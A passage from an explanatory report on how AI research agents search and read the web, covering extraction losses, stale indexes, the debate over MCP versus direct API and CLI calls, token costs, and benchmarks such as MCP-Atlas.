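4. **Convert the rest to text.** The package on PyPI turns web pages into Markdown, a simple text format that can preserve headings and tables. It also has to work out how the page encodes its characters, because a wrong guess can garble currency signs and accented names. For PDFs, it extracts only existing text, so a scanned page without a text layer comes back empty.
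5. **Cut the text to length.** The extractor may keep the beginning of the page or select passages that seem relevant. A definition in the first paragraph can then disappear from an excerpt about a table further down.

In this invented page, the `time` element shows readers only the day and month but stores the full date in its code:

```html
<nav>Home | Energy | Subscribe</nav>
<main>
  <h1>Battery pack prices</h1>
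  <time datetime="2026-03-04">March 4</time>
  <table>
    <tr><th>Year</th><th>Cars ($/kWh)</th><th>Storage ($/kWh)</th></tr>
    <tr><td>2024</td><td></td><td>140</td></tr>
    <tr><td>2025</td><td>100</td><td>90</td></tr>
  </table>
</main>
<footer>Correction: the 2025 storage price is $80, not $90.</footer>
```

A simple extractor that keeps only the visible text of the main section would produce this:

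```text
Battery pack prices
March 4
Year Cars ($/kWh) Storage ($/kWh)
2024 140
2025 100 90
```

The extractor dropped the empty cell, so the 2024 storage price now looks like the price for cars. It also ignored the page's code, which contained the year of publication, and removed the footer, which contained the correction. An agent would therefore report $90 for storage in 2025 and cite a page that gives the correct price as $80.

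Keeping the table in Markdown would preserve the columns but not the date or the correction notice. To keep those, the extractor would have to save the page's date separately and look for correction notices before removing the footer. An agent can avoid some of these losses by requesting the full page when a number matters, but it can't recover text the extractor has already removed.

### When results are missing or out of date

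An agent can't extract a page that its search didn't find. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI tested six models with web search on questions about the news. The models were weakest at finding relevant reports.

A search index can be out of date because the service can't revisit every page all the time. According to the venture capital firm a16z, Tavily and Valyu save computing power by visiting pages periodically and predicting which ones need another visit. A blog post may never change, while a shop's prices may need hourly updates. If the prediction is wrong, the agent gets an old price with no sign that it's old.

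Developers have some control over how recent the pages are. OpenAI's search uses the live web by default, but developers can choose a cached mode that searches only saved pages. Parallel lets developers set a maximum age for fetched pages. A recent copy can still contain old information, though. The age that Anthropic gives for a result and MCP's `lastModified` date show only when the content was last updated.

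A paywalled website may give the extractor the first two paragraphs of an article and a request to subscribe. If the extractor removes the request as clutter, the agent gets what looks like a short, complete article. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's deep research can avoid some paywalls by connecting to services the user already has access to, such as the financial databases FactSet and PitchBook. Readers without a subscription will still have trouble checking citations to these sources.

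Websites can also block crawlers. These blocks hide some kinds of sources more than others. For example, an agent that can't open a newspaper's site may rely on free pages that repeat its reporting. A different extractor may be able to open the page, but the site's owner may have meant to refuse all automated visitors.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can make in a given time. Parallel's search and fetch tools work without an account, but with lower limits than for paying users. A deep research system with several reader agents searching at once can reach the limit quickly. The server should then report an error so the agent can wait and try again. If it returns an empty list instead, the agent may decide there is nothing to find.

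Providers also withdraw search products. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its deep research models and two older search models, and did so three months later. It suggested general models as replacements, so developers had to change and retest their software. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for deep research models in most cases, but says preview models may get as little as two weeks.

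Changes within a service can be harder to notice than a shutdown. Parallel's current search interface returns an error if a request puts certain settings in their old places, so the developer knows what to fix. But its new MCP server ignores most of the URL settings that worked with the old one. A developer who changes servers without moving those settings will get results in the default mode and no error.

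## The cases for a shared protocol and for direct calls

A developer can also use a service such as Parallel or Brave without an MCP server. These services offer an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that other software can send, so the research agent's own code can submit a query and pass the results to the model. Some services also have a command-line interface (CLI), a program that a person or model runs by typing a command. In early 2026, several well-known developers argued that agents should use APIs and CLIs directly and that MCP mostly gets in the way.

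### The case for one standard

Without a standard, connecting AI applications to outside services takes "a custom integration for each pairing", according to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*. If N applications each connect to M services, developers must write N × M connectors. With MCP, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of N + M components.

| Applications | Services | Separate connectors | Clients and servers with MCP |
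|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 14 |

The protocol reduces the total only when (N − 1) × (M − 1) is greater than 1. With one application, that product is always zero, so by this count a single research agent is never enough to justify a standard.

But developers care less about the total than about their own share of it. If ten search companies have already built servers, the developer of an agent needs one client instead of ten connectors. The companies benefit too, because one server can reach both OpenAI's and Google's research products. Tom Moor, head of engineering at the project management software company Linear, told Cloudflare that "we built our server once on the standard" and that it works with any AI client Linear's users choose.

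The sum assumes that every client works with every server, which is only partly true. Differences in protocol versions and result field names bring back some of the N × M work.

A standard also makes services easier to swap. Traditionally, a programmer reads an API's documentation and writes code for that API. *Code Mode*, a 2025 Cloudflare post by Varda and Pai, points out that an agent can use an MCP server even if the agent's developer and the server's developer have never heard of each other's products, because the server supplies its own tool definitions. A developer may only have to change an address and an account key to try another search service. This is useful when the rankings of search services change within months, but the developer still has to check any instructions or settings written for the old service.

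Companies also want one place to control access and record what their agents do. Cloudflare sells a gateway that puts several MCP servers behind a single sign-in and one set of access rules (Carey, *Code Mode*, February 2026). A company could use such a gateway to let all its agents search the web but only a few read customer files. It could also control direct calls this way by sending them through its own gateway, but it would have to configure that gateway for each API's format.

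In a talk summarized in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*, Nick Cooper of OpenAI argues that building an MCP server makes developers think about what the user wants the model to do and leads them to offer fewer, more suitable tools. An email API, for example, can easily grow to hundreds of operations, all correct but many confusing to a model.

Many developers seem to skip that step. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) reports that Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 92% of the tools simply passed requests to an API. However, the servers offered a median of only 19% of the available operations, which may reflect careful selection or unfinished work.

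### How widely developers use MCP

Developers downloaded MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers, more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. These monthly figures cover the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby kits. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts the total since launch at more than 5 billion, including over 4.5 billion in the past year.

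These numbers show that MCP has become a routine part of AI software, but they are weak evidence of how much it is used for web research. Automated systems often download a new copy of the code each time they build or test a program. The count also covers every kind of use, and the same anniversary post includes examples of MCP servers for making music, editing 3D scenes and directing robot dogs.

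Downloads can also understate use. Someone who connects an assistant to a search company's remote server may download nothing, and one server can answer billions of tool calls, as Cloudflare's server for its own API has.

In June 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues found 148,919 GitHub repositories that matched MCP-related search terms. They removed empty, inactive and very small ones, which left 33,319. In 93.7% of these, developers were using MCP to build other software, such as tools for email, trading or biomedicine, rather than studying or extending the protocol.

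The number of new repositories peaked in March 2026, while downloads were much higher in November than a year before. The two trends don't necessarily conflict. A repository needed three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes) to count, and the newest ones had little time to meet any of these thresholds.

MCP seems to be common at large companies. Sourcegraph, which sells code search to them, reported in March 2026 that dozens of enterprises, all those the report's author had spoken to in three months, used MCP heavily. These were mostly software teams, and Sourcegraph offers its own product through MCP.

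### The case for calling services directly

On February 28, 2026, a post by the developer Eric Holmes, *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI*, reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News. Holmes argued that models already know how to use common command-line programs, so they don't need a new layer on top. He added that a command-line program is just a file on the computer, whereas an MCP server is a process that may fail to start. Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, also criticized MCP in March, writing "MCP sucks honestly".

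The programmer Armin Ronacher had made two of the main objections in July 2025: MCP took up too much of the context window, and its tools were hard to combine because the model usually had to carry results from one to the next. He suggested doing the same GitHub task with an MCP server and with GitHub's CLI to see the difference.

The complaint about combining tools is easiest to see in a command. Suppose a search service has a CLI called `websearch`, invented here, which returns JSON. A model could write:

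```bash
websearch "lithium-ion battery pack price per kWh by year" --json |
  jq '[.[] | select(.published >= "2026")]'
```

The vertical bar, called a pipe, sends the first program's output to the second. Here `jq`, a common program for handling JSON, keeps only the pages published since the start of 2026, so the others never reach the model. With an ordinary MCP tool call, the host puts the whole result into the context window, and the model has to find the recent pages itself.

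Tool definitions take up context before the first search. Most clients load every definition at the start, so a model connected to many servers may have to read hundreds of descriptions to use one tool. A model can call a familiar CLI without a definition, and it can usually run `--help` to learn about an unfamiliar one.

This advantage depends on the model being familiar with the program. A company's own CLI won't have appeared much in the training data, so the model has to read its instructions too. *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) argues that custom CLIs therefore cause the same context problem as MCP, but without its structure. One of Sourcegraph's customers found that an agent used a CLI for Jira, a project tracker, poorly and did much better with MCP tools that described each option. A new search company's CLI would probably be more like the Jira CLI than GitHub's.

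A CLI may also be easier for a model to use than a raw API. Willison quotes Jeremy Daer of the software company 37signals, who found that cheap, fast models could reliably use a CLI, while only expensive ones could manage the raw API. This applies when the model has to write the API request itself. If the developer has already written a search function, the model only supplies the query.

#### Signing in

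Sign-in is the other common complaint. A search service may need only an account key, which the developer's code can add to each request. A CLI typically has the user sign in once and then reuses the saved credentials. A remote MCP server may instead send the user through OAuth, a standard procedure for giving an application limited access to an account. Holmes questioned why a protocol for tools should handle sign-in at all.

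Willison (2026) quotes Sean Lynch, who says that MCP's real value is keeping sign-in outside the agent's context window, and that this alone would make it worth having. When a model types its own commands, it may be able to read a key saved on the same computer. With MCP, the host can hold the key and add it to requests without showing it to the model. A developer's own search function can do the same, so this is a stronger argument for MCP over CLIs than over APIs.

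The July revision dealt with some of the criticism by removing sessions and tightening the sign-in rules. David Cramer of Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, told Cloudflare that the revision had fixed much of the trouble with both sign-in and tools. A model still has to read a tool's definition before it can use the tool.

### What Perplexity gave up

The most cited example in the dispute is Perplexity, an AI search company. It held its first developer conference, Ask 2026, on March 11, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Denis Yarats, said there that the company was moving away from MCP internally and toward APIs and CLIs. His reasons were the space taken by tool definitions and the friction of signing in.

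Reports differ on how much space that was. Moon (2026) gives 143,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context window, or 72%, while *Perplexity Is Learning What I Learned Six Months Ago* (2026) gives 40% to 50%.

The 72% figure probably didn't come from Perplexity. *MCP Tool Overload* (Pilarinos, 2026) traces it to a test that Stephanie Goodman of AgentPMT published in February, before the conference. Goodman had connected three servers, for GitHub, browser control and a code editor. Roadie's *Why Your MCP Server Might Be Eating Your Context Window* credits the same numbers to a setup documented by another company, Apideck. Perplexity had not published an official explanation by April 6, according to Cerebras' *The Debate of MCP vs. CLI Centers on Speed* (2026). So neither percentage is good evidence of what Perplexity measured in its own systems.

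Descope's *MCP vs. CLI* points out that Perplexity also kept its public MCP server. The company could rewrite its internal agents together with the services they called. But its customers use many assistants, and an MCP server lets Perplexity reach those customers without writing a connector for each assistant.

A shared protocol makes it easy to change services only after somebody has built a server for the new one. By July 2026, Perplexity was encouraging customers to move from its older Sonar models to its Agent API. In Perplexity's own tests, the Agent API's "high" setting scored 79.67% on BrowseComp, against 29.10% for Sonar's deep research model, and cost about 27% more per query. A developer who wanted to switch could not find an MCP server for the Agent API and published an open-source one, *perplexity-agent-mcp* (2026).

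### Letting the model write the calls

A third approach keeps MCP but has the model write a short program that calls the tools, instead of writing one tool call at a time. The model reads only what the program prints. Cloudflare calls this Code Mode, and Anthropic calls it code execution with MCP.

In Cloudflare's original version, the host gets the tool definitions from each server and turns them into TypeScript functions. The model receives these functions and a single tool that runs code. The program it writes runs in a sandbox with no general internet access. When the program calls a function, the host adds any access key, sends the request to the right MCP server and returns the result to the program.

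Varda and Pai report that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, by writing code that calls them. They suggest that models are better at writing code than at calling tools directly because they have learned from millions of real programs but only a limited set of artificial tool calls.

#### Twenty results, two of them useful

Suppose an agent searches for battery prices and needs only results published in 2026 that give a price per kilowatt-hour. The search returns 20 results, of which two qualify. If each result takes up 400 tokens, an ordinary tool call adds 8,000 tokens to the context window, including 7,200 from results the agent doesn't need.

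With code execution, the model could write this program instead:

```ts
const results = await web_search({
  query: "lithium-ion battery pack price per kWh by year"
});

const kept = results.filter(
  (r) => r.published?.startsWith("2026") && r.passage.includes("/kWh")
);

console.log(JSON.stringify({
  kept,
  dropped: results.length - kept.length
}));
```

The server still returns all 20 results, but they go to the program. The model reads only what the last statement prints:

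```json
{
  "kept": [
    {
      "url": "https://example.org/packs",
      "published": "2026-03-04",
      "passage": "Car packs cost $100/kWh in 2025..."
    },
    {
      "url": "https://example.com/storage",
      "published": "2026-05-19",
      "passage": "Storage packs fell to $80/kWh..."
    }
  ],
  "dropped": 18
}
```

The two results take up about 800 tokens. The program and the extra output add about 150, so the total is less than an eighth of the original 8,000.

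But the model had to write the filter before it saw the results. A good page with no publication date would fail the first test, and one that wrote "per kilowatt-hour" in full would fail the second. The count of 18 dropped results doesn't reveal either mistake. Printing the address and date of each dropped result would add about 540 tokens, or 30 per result, and give the model a chance to notice. The program could also save all 20 results to a file so the agent could return to them without searching again.

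The model also needs to know the field names to write the program. Here, the server's output schema includes `published` and `passage`. In Varda and Pai's example, the search function's output type allows any data, so the model would have to guess the names or print a sample first. If a server returns its results as one block of text, the program has to parse that text, and a small change in the layout could break it.

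#### Savings and failures

How many tokens code execution saves depends on what was filling the context window. In Anthropic's best-known example, usage falls from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, mainly because the agent no longer loads tool definitions it doesn't need. Cloudflare later moved the technique into the server, where two tools, `search` and `execute`, give access to more than 2,500 API operations and take up about 1,000 tokens. A research agent with one search tool and one page reader has few definitions to remove, so almost all of its savings have to come from filtering results.

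Those savings are smaller but still useful. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, when Claude called its tools from code. Anthropic also found that the filtering it added to its own web search in February 2026 improved performance on two benchmarks of difficult searches by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens.

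The search company Tavily got much worse results with Anthropic's version. Anthropic's version averaged 1.46 million tokens and $4.65 per query, against 413,000 tokens and $0.37 for Tavily's own method, and the code that Claude wrote failed repeatedly, partly because of syntax errors. Both companies' results can be right, because Anthropic compared filtering with no filtering, while Tavily compared Anthropic's filtering with its own method. Each company was also testing something it sells. Still, Tavily's result shows that a model can use up the savings by repairing its own programs.

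Code execution also needs a secure sandbox, resource limits, and monitoring, none of which an ordinary tool call requires. Anthropic says the technique helps less with quick lookups and with tasks where the model should see all the intermediate results. Research often involves both. A program can safely remove duplicates from a list of search results, but the model should usually read the whole relevant part of a page before citing it.

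Critics of MCP can use the same technique without the protocol, since a program can call a search API just as easily. Cooper sees little difference between a model writing shell commands and one writing Python or TypeScript, because the shell is a programming language too. Cooper's answer on the choice between MCP and CLIs was "You clearly want both."

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from people describing different situations. A company that writes its own research agent and has a contract with one search provider controls its side of the connection and can plan for changes on the provider's side. It gains little from a standard and can call the API directly. An assistant that lets users add their own sources has to work with services its developers have never seen. Without a shared protocol, it would need a growing collection of connectors.

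*MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* argues that critics often fail to distinguish local servers from remote ones. A local server and a CLI both run on the user's computer, so one can often replace the other. A remote server also works for people who use an assistant in a browser and can't give it access to a command line.

The argument about context windows applies mostly to agents with dozens or hundreds of tools, and even these don't have to load every tool definition. According to Sourcegraph, the payments company Stripe has nearly 500 tools on one internal MCP server but gives each agent only a small set chosen for its work. For an agent that only searches and reads pages, the tool definitions may be shorter than a single search result. Its developer has more to gain from controlling what the search returns than from replacing the protocol.

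The sides differ most over who is responsible for the calls. Descope, which sells sign-in software, suggests asking whom the agent acts for. A CLI usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it, which is fine for a developer working alone. A company whose agent reads files for thousands of customers has to keep each customer's data separate, get their consent and record who authorized each request. Descope accepts that MCP doesn't provide all of this by itself, but says the protocol gives developers a structure to build on. An agent that searches only public pages with the company's own key needs much less authorization, although the company may still want to record its queries.

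Some companies use such records to supervise their staff as well as their agents. One Sourcegraph customer, with more than 2,000 developers, has an official list of MCP servers. Employees may use servers that aren't on the list, but the company monitors their devices to track that use.

Code execution makes these records harder to interpret. In the battery example, a gateway between the host and the server could log one search and all 20 results, though the model read only two of them. To find out why the report missed a source, an auditor would also need the program the model wrote and the program's output.

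## What MCP costs and how well agents use its tools

An early study found that MCP tools made language models both more expensive and less accurate. Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle?*, gave six models, including GPT-4, Claude 4 and Llama 4, 30 sets of MCP tools for searching the web, Wikipedia, programming forums and other sources. The models worked through 25 existing datasets with and without the tools:

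| Kind of task | Average change in score | Input tokens with MCP, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | −1.4% | 4 to 237 times as many |
| Reasoning, mostly exam questions | −10.2% | 23 to 81 times as many |
| Programming | −17.0% | 54 to 213 times as many |

Scores fell by an average of 9.5% across the three kinds of task. The reported fall for programming may be too large, because averaging the scores in the study's table gives about 14%.

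The study reports that input tokens grew by 3.25 to 236.5 times, but it calculates the two figures differently. GPT-4's input on the everyday tasks rose from 0.04 million tokens to 0.17 million, so the increase was 3.25 times the original amount and the new total was 4.25 times the original. The 236.5 figure compares the new total with the original, and it is approximate because its baseline of 0.04 million is rounded.

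### The protocol or the text

The study can't show how much of the damage came from MCP, because no group of runs received the same text by a route other than MCP. Most tasks also didn't require a search. For example, the models had to choose the best ending for a how-to article or solve an exam problem that already contained the necessary facts. The researchers prompted the models to use tools anyway and counted only the runs in which they did.

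Irrelevant text is therefore a more likely cause than the protocol, and Song and colleagues also suggest that outside information interfered with the models' reasoning. A result on a set of difficult math problems is consistent with this. With the tools, which included the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4's score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, while Claude 4's fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Both models used the same protocol, so the difference must come from their tool requests or how they used the results.

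Search helps much more on questions that need it, such as those in Artificial Analysis's tests. Every search service in the August results at least roughly doubled the agent's score on those tests. But the models in the 2025 study often didn't call a suitable tool even when they needed one. On 160 prompts that required outside information, such as the current weather, GPT-4 called a suitable tool in its first reply to 10% and Claude 4 to 38%. After a follow-up message, these figures rose to 34% and 86%.

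Later studies compared MCP with command-line tools instead of with no tools. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave models the same abilities through each interface and found that MCP used more tokens on some tasks and fewer on others. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-14B needed 57.1 model calls per task with MCP and 46.9 with the command line. Each call used about 4,500 tokens with either interface, so the extra calls raised MCP's total token use to roughly 23% above the command line's.

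*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP and CLIs on one software task, using five models and seven kinds of scaffolding (the software that runs a model and manages its context). Changing the scaffolding made more difference than switching between MCP and a CLI. A developer who switches from MCP to a CLI and rewrites the agent at the same time may therefore credit the CLI for savings that came from the rewrite.

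### Where the costs come from

#### Sending the messages

The protocol itself adds very little delay. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, sent 100 calls over each transport to a server that returned whatever it received. The median delay was 0.01 milliseconds over stdio and 0.39 milliseconds over HTTP on the same computer.

The estimated delay for a remote server in the same cloud region is about 30 milliseconds, which is the local result plus a typical network delay. A gateway would raise the estimate to about 62 milliseconds. A direct API call also crosses the network, so most of this delay isn't specific to MCP. It's also short compared with a web search that takes a second or two.

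*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher overheads of 50 milliseconds for a local server and 200 milliseconds for a remote one. The paper says these were measured but doesn't say how. The figures may include work that the echo test left out, such as running the tool.

#### Describing the tools

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the host has to send the tool definitions with each one. If an agent has 50 tools with definitions of 400 tokens each and makes 30 requests, each request includes 20,000 tokens of definitions, for a total of 600,000.

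The host also resends everything the agent has read so far. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens of search results, the second request includes 2,000 tokens of earlier results, the third includes 4,000, and the thirtieth includes 58,000. Together, the 30 requests contain 870,000 tokens of results. In general, with D tokens of definitions, R tokens of new results per turn and N requests, the total is:

```text
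N × D  +  R × N × (N − 1) / 2
```

The first part grows in proportion to the number of requests, while the second grows roughly with its square. Here is the same job with 50 tools and with only a search tool and a page reader:

| Illustration, 30 requests | 50 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in each request | 20,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Definitions in all requests | 600,000 | 24,000 |
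| Search results in all requests | 870,000 | 870,000 |
| Definitions as a share of both | 41% | 3% |

With only two tools, the definitions take up little of the model's context. Replacing MCP with a direct API call might not remove them, because the search function still needs a definition if the developer offers it to the model as a tool.

Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, recorded 820 completed tasks in Cline, a programming assistant and early MCP host. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read an average of about 165,000 tokens per task but wrote only 1,635. Prompts grew roughly in line with the number of tools.

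Cline also sends long instructions of its own, so MCP did not cause all of that reading. In ordinary traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average prompt was slightly longer than in the MCP tests.

#### What prompt caching saves

With prompt caching, the model's provider saves the work it did on the beginning of a prompt and charges less for that part if the next request begins with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 600,000 tokens of definitions would cost as much as 78,000 ordinary ones, because the first request would pay full price for 20,000 tokens and each of the other 29 would pay the equivalent of 2,000.

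The definitions would still occupy 20,000 tokens of the context window throughout the job, and the model would still have to choose among 50 tools. The saving also depends on servers listing their tools in a consistent order. If the order changes, the provider may have to process the definitions again, along with everything after them.

Caching also makes it cheaper to resend old search results. But if the host shortens or deletes old results to free up space, the prompt no longer matches the cached version from that point on.

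#### Reading the results

A server can save tokens by returning less text. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?* gives the example of Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. Playwright's MCP server used to return a snapshot of the whole page after every click and keystroke. Now it saves the snapshot to a file and returns a resource link, and the agent opens the file only if it needs to.

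The post's author, from a company that monitors websites, then gave Claude Code the same shopping task with Playwright's MCP server and with its CLI. In three runs of each, the MCP sessions ended with 48,000 to 50,000 tokens in the context window and the CLI sessions with 45,000 to 48,000. The test was very small, but both interfaces run on the same software, so the comparison is fairer than most.

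### Loading definitions only when needed

The usual remedy for long tool lists is progressive disclosure, which means showing the model a short index of tools and loading full definitions only when needed. With the 50 tools from the illustration, it could work like this:

1. The host gets all the definitions from the servers with `tools/list`, as usual, but keeps them out of the context window.
2. It gives the model a list of tool names and two general tools, one for looking up a definition and one for using a tool. Malik and colleagues call them `get_tool` and `invoke_tool`, and estimate that together they take up about 170 tokens.
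3. The model chooses a name from the list and requests its definition:

```json
{ "name": "get_tool", "arguments": { "name": "web_search" } }
```

4. The host returns the full definition, which adds 400 tokens to the conversation.
5. The model can now write a correct call:

```json
{
  "name": "invoke_tool",
  "arguments": {
    "name": "web_search",
    "args": { "query": "lithium-ion battery pack price per kWh by year" }
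  }
}
```

6. The host turns this into an ordinary `tools/call` request, so the server doesn't need to change. The definition stays in the conversation, and the model can search again without another lookup.

If each name in the index takes 10 tokens and the agent uses three tools, then the index, the general tools and the three tools' definitions add up to 1,870 tokens. Over 30 requests, that's at most about 56,000 tokens instead of 600,000.

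Each lookup also needs an extra request to the model, which has to process the whole conversation again. Early in the job this adds little work, but after the agent has collected 50,000 tokens of results, the model has to process at least that many to obtain a 400-token definition. The model may also fail to find a useful tool because its name is vague. An agent with only two tools would do better to load both definitions at the start.

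#### Estimates and measurements

Malik and colleagues say that loading every tool definition takes 2,000 to 55,000 tokens, against about 170 with progressive disclosure. They calculated the 55,000 by assuming that GitHub's server has 80 tools with about 700 tokens each, and the 170 by adding estimates of 80 and 90 tokens for the two general tools. They didn't measure either figure in an experiment. The 170 tokens don't include an index of the 80 tool names, so the model would need another way to learn what it can look up. They also exclude the definitions that the agent later loads. In the paper's example, an agent that uses two GitHub tools needs 1,570 tokens.

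Checkly reports that GitHub's tool definitions actually take up 17,800 tokens and that the definitions for Playwright's 48 tools take up 5,900. The GitHub figure is less than a third of the estimate, although the server's tools may have changed between the estimate and Checkly's report. Playwright's definitions average about 120 tokens each, so the number of tools alone is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions use.

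The paper also lists savings of 71% to more than 99% from other implementations. It describes these as independent, but they come from blogs, some of them by companies that sell the technique. Progressive disclosure is still good advice for long tool lists, because it saves context even with the smaller measured sizes. Claude Code already does this, keeping only the names of MCP tools in its context window until it needs one.

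### MCP-Atlas

Lower costs are of little use if an agent chooses the wrong tool or misreads the result. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test that covers several real MCP servers at once. The data company Scale AI developed it with a researcher at the National University of Singapore. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 servers and 220 tools, and experts spent an average of 4.6 hours on each task.

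The servers cover web search, maps, databases, programming, finance and office work. Among the general search servers, Oxylabs is needed for 155 tasks, Exa for 108, DuckDuckGo for 92 and Brave for 83. Many tasks combine search with something else, and 98.6% of all tasks require at least two servers, so the overall score is only a rough guide to how well a model would research the web.

In each task, the model gets between 6 and 37 tools, of which it needs 2 to 8. The rest are distractors, and the user doesn't name any tools in the request. In one example, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the date and location type of their advertising campaign with the highest engagement. The model has 12 tools but needs only three: one to search for papers and two to search a Notion workspace.

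#### Scoring

Each task has a list of facts, usually about five, that a correct answer should contain. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, compares the answer with each fact and gives 1 point, half a point or none. A model passes the task if these points average at least 0.75.

In the advertising task, three campaigns tie for the highest engagement. An agent that stops after finding one might get full marks for the two facts about the paper, half marks for the dates and locations, and nothing for the tie. It would fail with an average of 0.6.

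This scoring lets an agent use any suitable tools in any order. But the judge is given only the expected fact and the final answer, so it doesn't check citations, and an agent can add a false statement without losing points. The judge also accepts most numbers within 5% of the expected value. For a battery report, it could accept $104 per kilowatt-hour when the source gives $100.

The researchers had three models grade every answer to see how much the choice of judge mattered. A tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge, so small gaps between the top models mean little.

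#### Scores

In the May 2026 results for 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 78.2%. GLM-5.1, the best model with open weights, passed 75.6%. OpenAI's o3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 were at the bottom, with 44.5% and 40.2%. Muse Spark averaged 121 seconds per task and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.

Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reported pass rates of 0.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 35.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 on an earlier version of the test. *Help or Hurdle?* tested models closely related to these two, which is another reason not to apply its results to current agents.

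The old and new scores aren't directly comparable because Scale AI changed the rules in April 2026. It changed the judge, began retrying after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% under the old rules to about 70% in the May results, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 54.1% to about 70%, although neither model had become more capable.

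The top pass rate on Scale AI's leaderboard is 83.6%. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, last updated on June 20, 2026, lists 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's own test. CodingFleet warns against comparing that score with Google's 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each company used its own scaffolding.

#### What goes wrong

An LLM judge also sorted about 6,900 failures by their main cause:

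| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the evidence incorrectly | 12.0% |
| Used no tools | 10.5% |
| Didn't recover from a tool error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Wrote a faulty tool call | 6.9% |
| Invented facts | 4.1% |
| Made a logical error | 4.1% |
| Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% |

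The four causes that involve calling tools make up 36.7% of the total. A better connection could help with some of those, but the other 63.3% come from how the model interpreted the task or used what it found.

Stopping too early accounted for 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures but only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's. Combining the evidence incorrectly accounted for 11.2% of GPT-5.4's failures and 19.8% of GPT-5.5's. A larger share of failures doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes of that kind. But when GPT-5.5 failed, it was more likely to have the evidence already in its context window, and a faster or cheaper connection wouldn't prevent those failures.

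Some models still don't look for evidence when they should. In 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures, it didn't call any tools, even though the tasks depended on outside information. For Muse Spark, the share was 1.8%.

### Other tests of MCP tools

Several other benchmarks also test agents with real MCP servers, including MCP-Universe, LiveMCPBench, MCP-Bench, Toolathlon and MCPMark. Bandi and colleagues compare their sizes and methods:

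| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | Programs, with some answers checked against live data |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 | LLM judge rates the result as a whole |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 | LLM judge rates the result as a whole |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | Programs written for the tasks |
| MCPMark | 5 | About 50 | 127 | Programs written for the tasks |

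The grading method matters especially for search. If a task is to find a current price, a fixed answer soon goes out of date, and an agent that finds the new price would be marked wrong. MCP-Universe can look up the correct answer when it grades the task. MCP-Atlas instead instructs task writers to use facts that should stay valid during the testing period, which makes scores easier to compare but leaves out much of what people search for.

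LiveMCPBench is a better test than MCPMark of whether an agent can find the right tool in a large collection, because it has 527 tools and MCPMark has no deliberate distractors. However, LiveMCPBench has only 95 tasks, so each is worth about one percentage point and the benchmark can't separate models with similar scores. A judge that rates whole answers may also favor a longer answer over an equally correct short one.

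### How server errors spread

Most of these benchmarks start with working servers. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines what goes wrong when developers build servers, using 3,282 closed bug reports from 279 Python projects. Only 407 of the reports, about one in eight, concerned MCP itself.

Those faults were mostly in the connections between components. About 32% involved the server and its tools, 29% the server and the host, and 27% the server's installation or environment. For example, a single line of code can make a local server fail if it prints a log message such as "Searching..." to standard output, because the message enters the same stream as the server's JSON replies and the client may be unable to read them.

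Other faults appear only after a successful call. Some servers returned so much data that it exceeded the model's context limit or led the model to keep requesting more. In a survey of 41 people who work with MCP, two-thirds of those who answered the question reported problems with tool responses. The researchers had gathered more than 10,000 email addresses for the survey, so the few who replied may have had more trouble than most.

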